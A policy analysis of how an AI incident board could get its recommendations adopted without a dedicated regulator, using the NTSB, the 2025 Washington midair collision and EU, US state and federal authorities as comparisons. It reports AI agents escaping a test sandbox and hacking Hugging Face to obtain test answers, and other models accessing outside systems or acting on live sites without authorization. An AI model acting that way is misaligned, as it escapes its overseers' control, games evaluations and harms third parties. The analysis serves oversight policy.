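# Getting AI incident investigation recommendations adopted without a dedicated AI regulator

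## How accident boards get recommendations adopted in transport

An accident board is an independent public body that investigates accidents to keep them from happening again. Once its investigators know what went wrong, it can publish recommendations, which are formal requests that a named recipient, such as a government agency, a company, a trade association or a standards body, take a stated action. It cannot make rules or punish anyone. The best-known accident board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations to over 2,470 recipients since 1967, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

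People who want AI accidents investigated often point to the NTSB as a model. An accident board for AI incidents (an AI board) is so far only a proposal, and none has a standing legal mandate. In transport, a recommendation often takes effect because a sector regulator turns it into a rule that binds the whole industry. A sector regulator is an agency with standing power to make and enforce safety rules for one industry, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Department of Transportation that regulates American aviation. The United States has no equivalent for AI, so an AI board would have to get its recommendations carried out some other way. How much harder that would be depends on how much the regulator contributes in transport. The NTSB's published results allow a rough estimate of that contribution.

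### Why a board that cannot give orders

Congress took almost fifty years to separate accident investigation from rule-making. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Commerce Department in charge of finding the causes of aircraft accidents. The job moved to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, and in 1967 Congress set up the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress removed the board from the department, reasoning that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent from any other". The department has broad operating and regulatory duties across the transport system, so an honest investigation may well lead to criticism of it.

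Because the NTSB is independent of the FAA, its investigators can fault the FAA without criticizing their own employer, as they did after a midair collision in 2025. On the night of January 29, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, along with its failure to review such routes regularly and to act on earlier recommendations about the risk.

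Accident boards also leave guilt and liability to prosecutors and courts. The pilots, controllers and mechanics involved usually know the most about what happened, and they have less reason to hold back when the investigator is not building a case against them. The NTSB is a partial exception because it reviews some penalties, though it does not start them. Its administrative law judges hear appeals from pilots and mechanics when the FAA acts against their certificates, and mariners can appeal to the full board after going through the Coast Guard's own judges and its vice commandant.

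The drawback of this arrangement is that the board has to persuade. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, a page of advice for recipients, says, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment."

### From finding to rule

An investigation ends with findings, which are numbered statements of the board's conclusions. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, presented the findings from the Washington case to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026; DCA is the airport's code). In the control tower that night, one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and about 90 seconds before the crash he had 12 aircraft on his frequency. The board found that keeping the two jobs combined had increased his workload and hurt his performance. It also found that the tower had enough people on duty to split them,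 so the jobs were combined because of the supervisor's decision, not short staffing. The board then recommended, among other things, that the FAA make tower supervisors log every such combination of jobs and their reason for it.

Under section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must send the board a formal written response to each recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. The Secretary must choose whether to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it, and must give a proposed timetable for any part adopted and detailed reasons for any part refused. The board must make both the recommendation and the response public. This duty to respond does not require the Secretary to carry anything out.

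The statute requires a reply only from the Secretary of Transportation, who answers for the department's agencies, including the FAA. The board also asks companies and the armed forces to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, but it cannot require them to. After the Washington collision, the NTSB (2026) wrote to the Secretary of the Army that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days". It used the same wording in its letter to the FAA, for which a reply is required.

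The board itself judges each reply. Staff read the reply, board members approve a classification, and the board tells the recipient the result. Two of the status codes matter most here. "Closed, acceptable" means the recipient did what the board asked or something as good. "Open, unacceptable" means the board finds the answer inadequate so far and keeps the recommendation in force. If the board concludes that a recipient will never act, it can close the recommendation as unacceptable.

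When the board gives up on a recommendation to the Secretary or the Coast Guard, it must now say so in its yearly report. In 2024 Congress amended section 1116 of the same title, *Reports, studies, and retrospective reviews*, to require a list of all such recommendations that the board closed as unacceptable in the preceding 12 months, with the explanations of both sides. The list for 2025 has seven entries. In one, from 2019, the board had asked the FAA to bring all commercial air tours in powered airplanes and helicopters under a single set of national standards. The FAA considered the matter dealt with because a 2024 rule had extended safety management systems (formal company procedures for finding and controlling risks) to air tour operators, among others. The board answered that such a system is no substitute for national standards, and closed the recommendation because the FAA intended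 to do nothing more.

When a regulator agrees to write a new rule that a board has recommended, the board does not control what the rule says. The regulator publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule, and the board is one commenter among many. In 2021 the NTSB asked the FAA to require safety assessments of the antiskid systems in new airliner designs, covering the possibility that someone would cross the wires. The FAA was preparing a rule that could have included this requirement, but in March 2023 the board warned that the draft would not satisfy the recommendation. The final rule, issued in August 2024, did not meet the board's concerns, and the recommendation became another of the seven entries.

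Uptake can therefore mean that the recipient agrees, that the recipient acts, or that the hazard falls. After the Washington collision, the Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations it received, or at least with their intent, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. Closing a helicopter route is an example of action. The hazard falls only if aircraft over Washington become less likely to collide, which the NTSB's status labels do not track.

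Action can also fail to address the hazard. Since 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to broadcast their position through ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk* (Funk, 2026) reports that the Black Hawk was flying without it because of security concerns, even though it was only on a training flight. Homendy concedes in the annual report that the board's success is hard to quantify because it consists of things that do not happen. One of the Washington recommendations, that the FAA define a "close proximity encounter" and keep a public database of them, would help by letting anyone see whether near misses were getting rarer.

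### Regulators and everyone else in 2025

The NTSB reports that recipients have carried out the recommended action in 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed over its history. In 2025, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. The agencies that make transport rules, which are the Coast Guard and the agencies of the Transportation Department, accounted for 36 of the acceptable closures and 7 of the unacceptable ones. The table compares these agencies with all other recipients and includes the recommendations classified as "open, unacceptable" at the end of the year.

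| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Open, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| US Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other Transportation Department bodies | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| **All of the above** | **36** | **7** | **197** |
| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | – |

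For the agencies, 36 of 43 closures (84%) were acceptable, compared with 77 of 82 (94%) for all other recipients. Taken at face value, recipients with no power to make transport rules did better than those with it, which might lead someone planning an AI board to conclude that regulators are dispensable.

The adoption rates for Transportation Department agencies and for everyone else are not directly comparable, mainly because the board asks the two groups for different things. After the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, it asked a county emergency management agency to update its response plans with the lessons of the accident, and the agency did so. One office can do that at modest cost. The board asks the FAA to have whole fleets re-equipped or to rewrite the standards for an entire line of business, and the FAA has to justify the cost to everyone affected. Agencies get small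 requests too. One of the 2025 successes was a bulletin in which the pipeline regulator encouraged operators to adopt safety management systems but did not require them to. "Everyone else" also includes states, counties, associations and federal bodies outside the Transportation Department, as well as companies, so the 94% figure is not a rate for private companies alone.

The percentages also leave out refusals that are still open. All five of the closures for NHTSA, which regulates car safety, were acceptable, but the agency has another 62 open recommendations on which the board considers its response unacceptable. A refusal enters the closure figures only when the board gives up and closes the recommendation, which can take years. The refused FAA recommendations that the board closed in 2025 dated from 2019 and 2021, and the Coast Guard's from 2012. The 197 open cases built up over many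 years while the 36 acceptable closures come from a single year, so dividing one by the other gives no meaningful rate. But with so many cases open, 84% probably overstates how often these agencies do what the board wants.

The ten-point gap is fragile. Six of the agencies' seven unacceptable closures belong to the FAA, and three of those six concerned closely related questions about how it oversees commercial flights such as air tours and aerial photography. If four of the six had been acceptable, the agencies would have scored 93%. Without the FAA, the agencies' figure is 27 of 28, slightly ahead of everyone else. There were also fewer acceptable closures than usual in 2025, 113 against an annual average of 188 over the five years to 2025.

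A further difficulty, which matters more for AI, is that the transport figures are a poor guide to how companies would behave without a regulator. More data from transport would not fix this. An airline or a railroad that receives an NTSB recommendation knows that a regulator could later impose the same measure, and it may prefer to move early and on its own terms. Many act before the NTSB recommends anything. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, which are changes that its investigations brought about without a formal request. For instance, Philadelphia's transit authority cut the speed at which trains approach end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour after a light rail vehicle hit a bumping post. The figures do not separate the influence of the board's evidence from that of the regulator in the background.

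### The Washington collision

After the January 2025 aviation accident, conditions for getting a board's recommendations adopted were about as favorable as they could be. The accident was the deadliest in the United States since 2001, the evidence was extensive, and the main recipient of the recommendations was a regulator with full legal power over civil aviation.

The regulator acted quickly on one point. The Black Hawk had been following a published helicopter route, Route 4, that could put helicopters as little as 75 feet below airplanes landing on one of the runways. After an earlier near miss, a working group had recommended moving or removing the route, but the FAA had not done so, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. In March 2025, early in the investigation, the NTSB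 issued two urgent recommendations, and by the board's account the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The FAA closed the dangerous stretch of the route and in January 2026 followed up with an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. An accident board cannot close a helicopter route itself, and persuading each operator to avoid it would have been slower and less certain.

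The full investigation concluded that month, and the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) described systemic failures by both the FAA and the Army. The board issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The other nine went to bodies including a Pentagon aviation policy board, the Transportation Department and its inspector general.

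In its most contested recommendation, the board asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with a spoken warning, on every aircraft that flies where ADS-B Out is compulsory. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the Black Hawk was not using it. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows the pilot nearby aircraft. In a simulation of the accident, the NTSB (2026) found that such equipment would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds and again 35 seconds before the collision.

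The board has argued for an ADS-B In mandate since February 2008, when the FAA was writing the rule that made only ADS-B Out compulsory. In 2021, after two air tour planes collided in Alaska, it made a narrower recommendation covering commuter and charter operators. The FAA agreed that the equipment contributes to safety but preferred to encourage voluntary adoption, since a rule could take several years. The board said in 2022 that this was not enough. Almost a year and a half later, according to The Air Current, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would pursue no others for the time being. It repeated this in 2024. The FAA's argument about delay now looks weak, because the years a rule would have taken have passed anyway.

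The FAA's answers to the Washington recommendations appeared on May 18, 2026, the last day of the 90-day window. A spokesperson said the agency had already fully addressed seven of the 33 and planned to finish more than half by the end of 2027. Many of the other answers promised only to review or evaluate. On ADS-B In, the FAA wrote that it would "initiate rulemaking to address equipage and other operating requirements", and added that legislation might determine the timing and the approach. It did not say that the rule would require the equipment the board had asked for.

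In September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 answers unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, explained that the board uses that label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long. The FAA had not necessarily carried out the recommendations behind the other 22 answers.

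By then Congress was considering two competing bills. The Senate had unanimously passed the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in December 2025, but the House voted on it under fast-track rules that require a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short. The House had its own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, which the NTSB declined to support as introduced because, among other gaps, it did not fully carry out the ADS-B In recommendation. The House passed its version in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10, but Congress left for its summer recess without a final bill. In July, after the recess had begun, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that on many of the serious safety gaps "we are no closer today".

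*Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that on November 17 House and Senate committee leaders announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft, but had not settled the military provisions. On December 7 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced that four committees, including both Armed Services committees, had agreed on a final text. It keeps the Senate bill's name, mandates ADS-B In, orders safety reviews of helicopter routes and narrows the exemption that let military aircraft fly near busy airports without transmitting. Both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it before it becomes law.

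The FAA could have required ADS-B In on civil aircraft without any of this, at any time since the board first pressed for it in 2008. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters in July that the agency could go ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. That preference probably makes some sense, because a mandate would settle an argument about costs that the agency would otherwise have to win by itself. A regulator has the power to compel changes, which an accident board lacks, but it may not use it. The FAA used that power to close Route 4 but has not used it to require ADS-B In. Even if the ROTOR Act passes, the FAA will still have to put it into effect.

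## Finding who could act on an AI board's findings today

The FAA can order airlines to fit new equipment, though it sometimes chooses not to. It is less clear who could give AI companies such orders. Congress has not created an agency to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But several authorities have some power over these companies, either under new AI laws or under older laws written for other purposes. An incident in the summer of 2026 drew in many of these authorities.

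### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, and OpenAI had confined them to an isolated test environment. Without being told to, they escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests.

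Two investigations followed, and both depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI ran one itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI agents, ran the other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on one week in July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

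An accident board would want those questions answered. In the Washington case, the NTSB traced the controller's double workload to a supervisor's decision. At OpenAI, the comparable question is why nobody stopped the tests sooner. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but no outsider with full access has checked its account.

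OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's changes after the incident. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, whenever they use tools in training or testing. It is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and writing clearer rules about who can halt a test. When the most severe alerts go off, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An accident board might well have recommended the same measures, but OpenAI chose them itself, will judge its own progress on them, and cannot impose them on other developers.

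An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported. OpenAI also notified the European Union. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

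California had a reporting law in force, but it did not cover the hack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law covers a short list of critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and KQED noted that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

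### The authorities and their powers

The table lists the bodies with some power over AI developers in early December 2026 and what each could do with a recommendation from an AI board.

| Body | Legal power | Recommendations it could enforce | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, request fixes or withdrawal; the Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Safety measures at a named developer of general-purpose models | Reach over unreleased models is in dispute; no duty to answer an outside board |
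| EU national authorities | Enforce bans on certain practices and transparency rules for many AI systems | Ending a banned practice; labeling AI content | Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| California (SB 53) | Receive incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | Measures that a developer has already put in its own safety framework | No power to dictate what the framework contains |
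| New York (RAISE Act) | Receive incident reports; oversee large developers; seek penalties | Proper reporting and publication | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Withholding or restricting a particular model | Serves national security; a poor tool for repairing faults |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Executive direction, without enforcement powers from Congress | None directly; it can press companies to disclose and repair | A company that refuses faces no set penalty |
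| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | Keeping a safety promise; a security program under a settlement | One company at a time, usually after harm |
| State attorneys general | Sue under state consumer and nuisance law | Changes that a court orders or a settlement includes | Slow and adversarial |
| Regulators of medicine, vehicles and finance | Approve, inspect or recall products, or supervise firms | Fixes to AI in a device, a car or a bank | Little reach over the developer of the underlying model |

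### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. The providers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

Suppose an AI board found that a developer had left its monitoring switched off during internal tests, and recommended that it never do so again. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the steps the AI Office could take. It could demand documents from the developer and, if those did not settle the matter, evaluate the model, with help from independent experts and access to the source code if necessary. It could then request changes. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows a request for mitigation measures only if the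 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The AI Office would therefore have to reach a similar finding by its own procedure rather than simply adopt the board's.

Before requesting anything, the Office can open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. This is probably the most promising way to get a board's recommendation adopted in the EU. The board would supply the remedy, and the developer would agree to it under some pressure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent.

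So far the Office has mostly asked for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests to August 24. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on reporting by Euronews, says the Office wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. It wrote because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

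On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points to guidance in which the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and reserves formal powers for concerns that dialogue does not resolve. That order makes sense for a new enforcer, but it means a developer can go a long time before anyone compels it to do anything. Uuk also reports an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers, urging the EU to follow up the questions with every further step, up to fines and removal from the market.

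It is unclear whether the Act covers an incident like this. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Office would find it hardest to claim jurisdiction over a case involving only unreleased models.

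When an incident is reportable, the developer must tell the AI Office about both the incident and "possible corrective measures", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Office could compare the measures the developer proposes with an AI board's recommendations.

The Office is also small. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that holds the new powers. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office might welcome an AI board's investigations because they would save it work, but it might equally lack the people to read them and follow them up.

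National authorities in the member states handle much of the rest of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that they share responsibility for the bans on harmful practices and for the transparency rules, such as the one requiring chatbots to tell users they are not human. These authorities would matter more to an AI board once the rules on high-risk systems apply, because those rules cover AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. But the Commission confirmed that the EU had postponed these rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

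### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented it as a way to protect the public without slowing innovation. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue.

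The framework is more useful to an AI board than the incident reports. Developers have to follow the safety policies they publish, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained while SB 53 was still a bill. If a company wrote an AI board's recommendation to monitor agents during internal tests into its framework, then quietly stopped monitoring them, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 cannot make a company adopt the recommendation in the first place, and a company that changes its mind can amend the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

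Officials do not know how well this works. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, believes his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but it would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not require.

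California has since added two laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 tells a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. An AI board could send its findings to these organizations and ask them to test for the same failures, but they are one to two years away.

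New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office may become the closest thing in the United States to a dedicated AI regulator, although it will mainly oversee publishing and reporting duties. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody knows yet how the office will treat outside recommendations.

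### Export controls and the White House

The most forceful act by any American authority came from the Commerce Department, which has no particular responsibility for AI safety. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls, the rules on which technology may leave the country or reach foreign nationals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the outcome a licensing system in practice, even though a presidential order from the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

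An AI board might want this power used to take a dangerous model off the market, since it worked within days and without a new law, but it suits few other recommendations. Most accident findings call for a fix, such as better monitoring or a clearer chain of command, which an export ban does not bring about. The department could in principle attach safety conditions to a license. But export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy interests, and the department usually gives little public explanation for its decisions under that law. A board that recommended a safety condition might never learn whether the department had considered it.

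The federal government's voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models before release has the same drawback. LaCasse reported in September that the White House had shared the outline with a handful of companies but had not published the details. More than two dozen advocates had asked for them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had gone to court. An AI board would have trouble recommending changes to a procedure it is not allowed to read.

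*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the first weeks of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force the White House set up in October. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website instead of a practice copy as intended, the task force said developers had to report such incidents "immediately" and repair any damage quickly. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling such incidents.

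A White House task force can get a developer's attention, particularly when the same administration has recently forced two models off the market. But no statute backs its demand with a penalty for staying silent, and a later administration could drop it. The word "immediately" also leaves room for long delays. Hoefer cites another Anthropic model, which sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A company cannot disclose what it has not detected, so a disclosure rule needs an accompanying recommendation on detection. The task force is one of the few federal bodies to which a board could address that recommendation.

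### Consumer law

The FTC can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, whatever the technology. If a developer tells customers that it monitors its agents but doesn't, the FTC can treat that as deception. Its settlements often require a company to maintain a security program and submit to outside assessments for as long as 20 years, so a recommendation included in a settlement could stay in force for years. But the FTC needs a violation first. If a developer has made no promises and caused no obvious harm to consumers, the FTC may have little basis to act, however dangerous the developer's testing is.

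State attorneys general have similar powers and have used them more. In August 2026, a group of 15 told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). The coalition was demanding transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

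There have also been lawsuits, though most have little to do with runaway agents. In June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and disregarded expert warnings. Eight more attorneys general sued on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

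California's November 16 suit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face incident. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

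Bonta wants a court order against the company's practices, repayment of money that people lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer the company misled. But the order would probably matter more than the money, since it could require specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models. An AI board's recommendations would give the state a list of changes to ask for.

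Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI that he can enforce. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a POLITICO report, says that when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. No other developer is party to the agreement, so a recommendation made binding this way would apply only to OpenAI.

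Relying on prosecutors could lead companies to resist an AI board's questions if the board became known for supplying evidence to attorneys general. The subpoena dispute shows how a company behaves when the people questioning it can sue it. Accident boards leave blame to others partly to avoid this.

### Medicine, vehicles and finance

Some industries that use AI already have strong regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices that contain AI before doctors can use them, and it can order a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order the recall of a car with a dangerous driving system, and it requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Bank supervisors can examine how a bank uses AI to approve loans and tell it to fix any problems they find.

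For these products, an AI board would be in much the same position as the NTSB. The NTSB already investigates some crashes involving automated driving, but this has not guaranteed results, as NHTSA's many unacceptable responses to the board show.

But these regulators oversee products and the firms that use them, while many faults begin with the developer of the underlying model. If a hospital's software gave bad advice because of a flaw in a general-purpose model, the FDA might be able to make the device maker switch models or add a check. It would have much less influence over how the developer trains the model, and the same flaw would remain in every other product built on it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of a medical device, a car or a bank, so none of these regulators had authority over them.

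### Whether there is really no regulator

The EU's AI Office is a partial exception to the premise that AI has no regulator. It can investigate developers, require changes and, through the Commission, fine them, and these powers are permanent. Unlike the FAA, it has little freedom to create obligations. The Commission can fill in details of what the AI Act requires, but only the EU's legislators can add new requirements. If a board recommended something new for the whole industry, the Office would have to fit it under an existing obligation or pursue it one developer at a time.

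The AI Office does not have to answer an AI board either. Under the Act, a panel of 60 independent experts can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. The alert allows the Office to evaluate a model but does not require it to. An AI board would have less standing than the panel, so it might do best to persuade the panel first.

The premise that there is no dedicated AI regulator is closer to the truth in the United States. Several agencies have powers they could use, and the Commerce Department has shown how drastic those powers can be, but no agency's job includes considering an AI board's findings. The Secretary of Transportation has to respond to the NTSB, while no American official has a similar duty toward a body that investigates AI incidents.

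Administrative law provides a partial substitute. Anyone can petition a federal agency to write a rule, and an agency that refuses must briefly say why. An AI board could submit a recommendation as a petition to get some response. But the general law sets no fixed deadline for a response, the board may learn little from a short refusal, and an agency can only write rules on matters over which Congress has given it authority.

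Suppose an AI board recommended that every frontier developer adopt OpenAI's new monitoring policy. The AI Office could seek it from each developer that sells in the EU, after an evaluation, if it could connect the failure behind the recommendation to a systemic risk. California could hold a developer to the policy once the developer had put it in its framework. An attorney general could get one company to adopt it, perhaps years later, and the FTC could do the same if it found a deceptive promise. The Commerce Department could threaten to keep a model off the market until the developer agreed, though that would stretch the purpose of export controls. None of them could impose the same requirement on every developer from a set date, as the FAA does with a new rule.

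### The dispute in Congress

On December 2, 2026, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on hacks AI agents had carried out over the previous six months. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a split between those who want new rules and those who think the government should first enforce existing laws.

Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies that build models capable of such breaches must also be responsible for securing the systems they run. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators access. Members of both parties had already outlined a similar bill in November.

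On the other side, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before considering more. He mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and statutes on fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, wanted Congress to "put our existing laws to work" and called for more aggressive action by agencies such as the FTC.

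The hacking law is a weak example for Burlison's case. As Johnson explains, criminal liability requires specific intent to access a computer without authorization, and in many of these incidents no person asked the agent to break in or suggested it. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Missouri Republican, has proposed changing the law to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do, which suggests he does not think the current wording is enough.

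Chilson had a better argument. He said that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. The law can require them to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they do not. This fits OpenAI's admission that it missed warning signs. But a court or an agency can only judge whether people took reasonable care if it knows what they knew and when, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine most of that. California has subpoena power and says it still could not get the information. Enforcing existing law would therefore be much easier with the reporting and access Plummer asked for, so the two positions are less opposed than they sounded at the hearing.

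Burlison also warned that a regulation can take two or three years, by which time the technology will probably look entirely different. The FAA made a similar argument against requiring ADS-B In. The objection is more serious for AI, because models change much faster than airplanes, but how serious depends on what the rule requires. A requirement to use one particular kind of test environment could be out of date before it took effect, but keeping records of what agents did, or letting investigators in after a serious incident, would probably still make sense several generations of models later.

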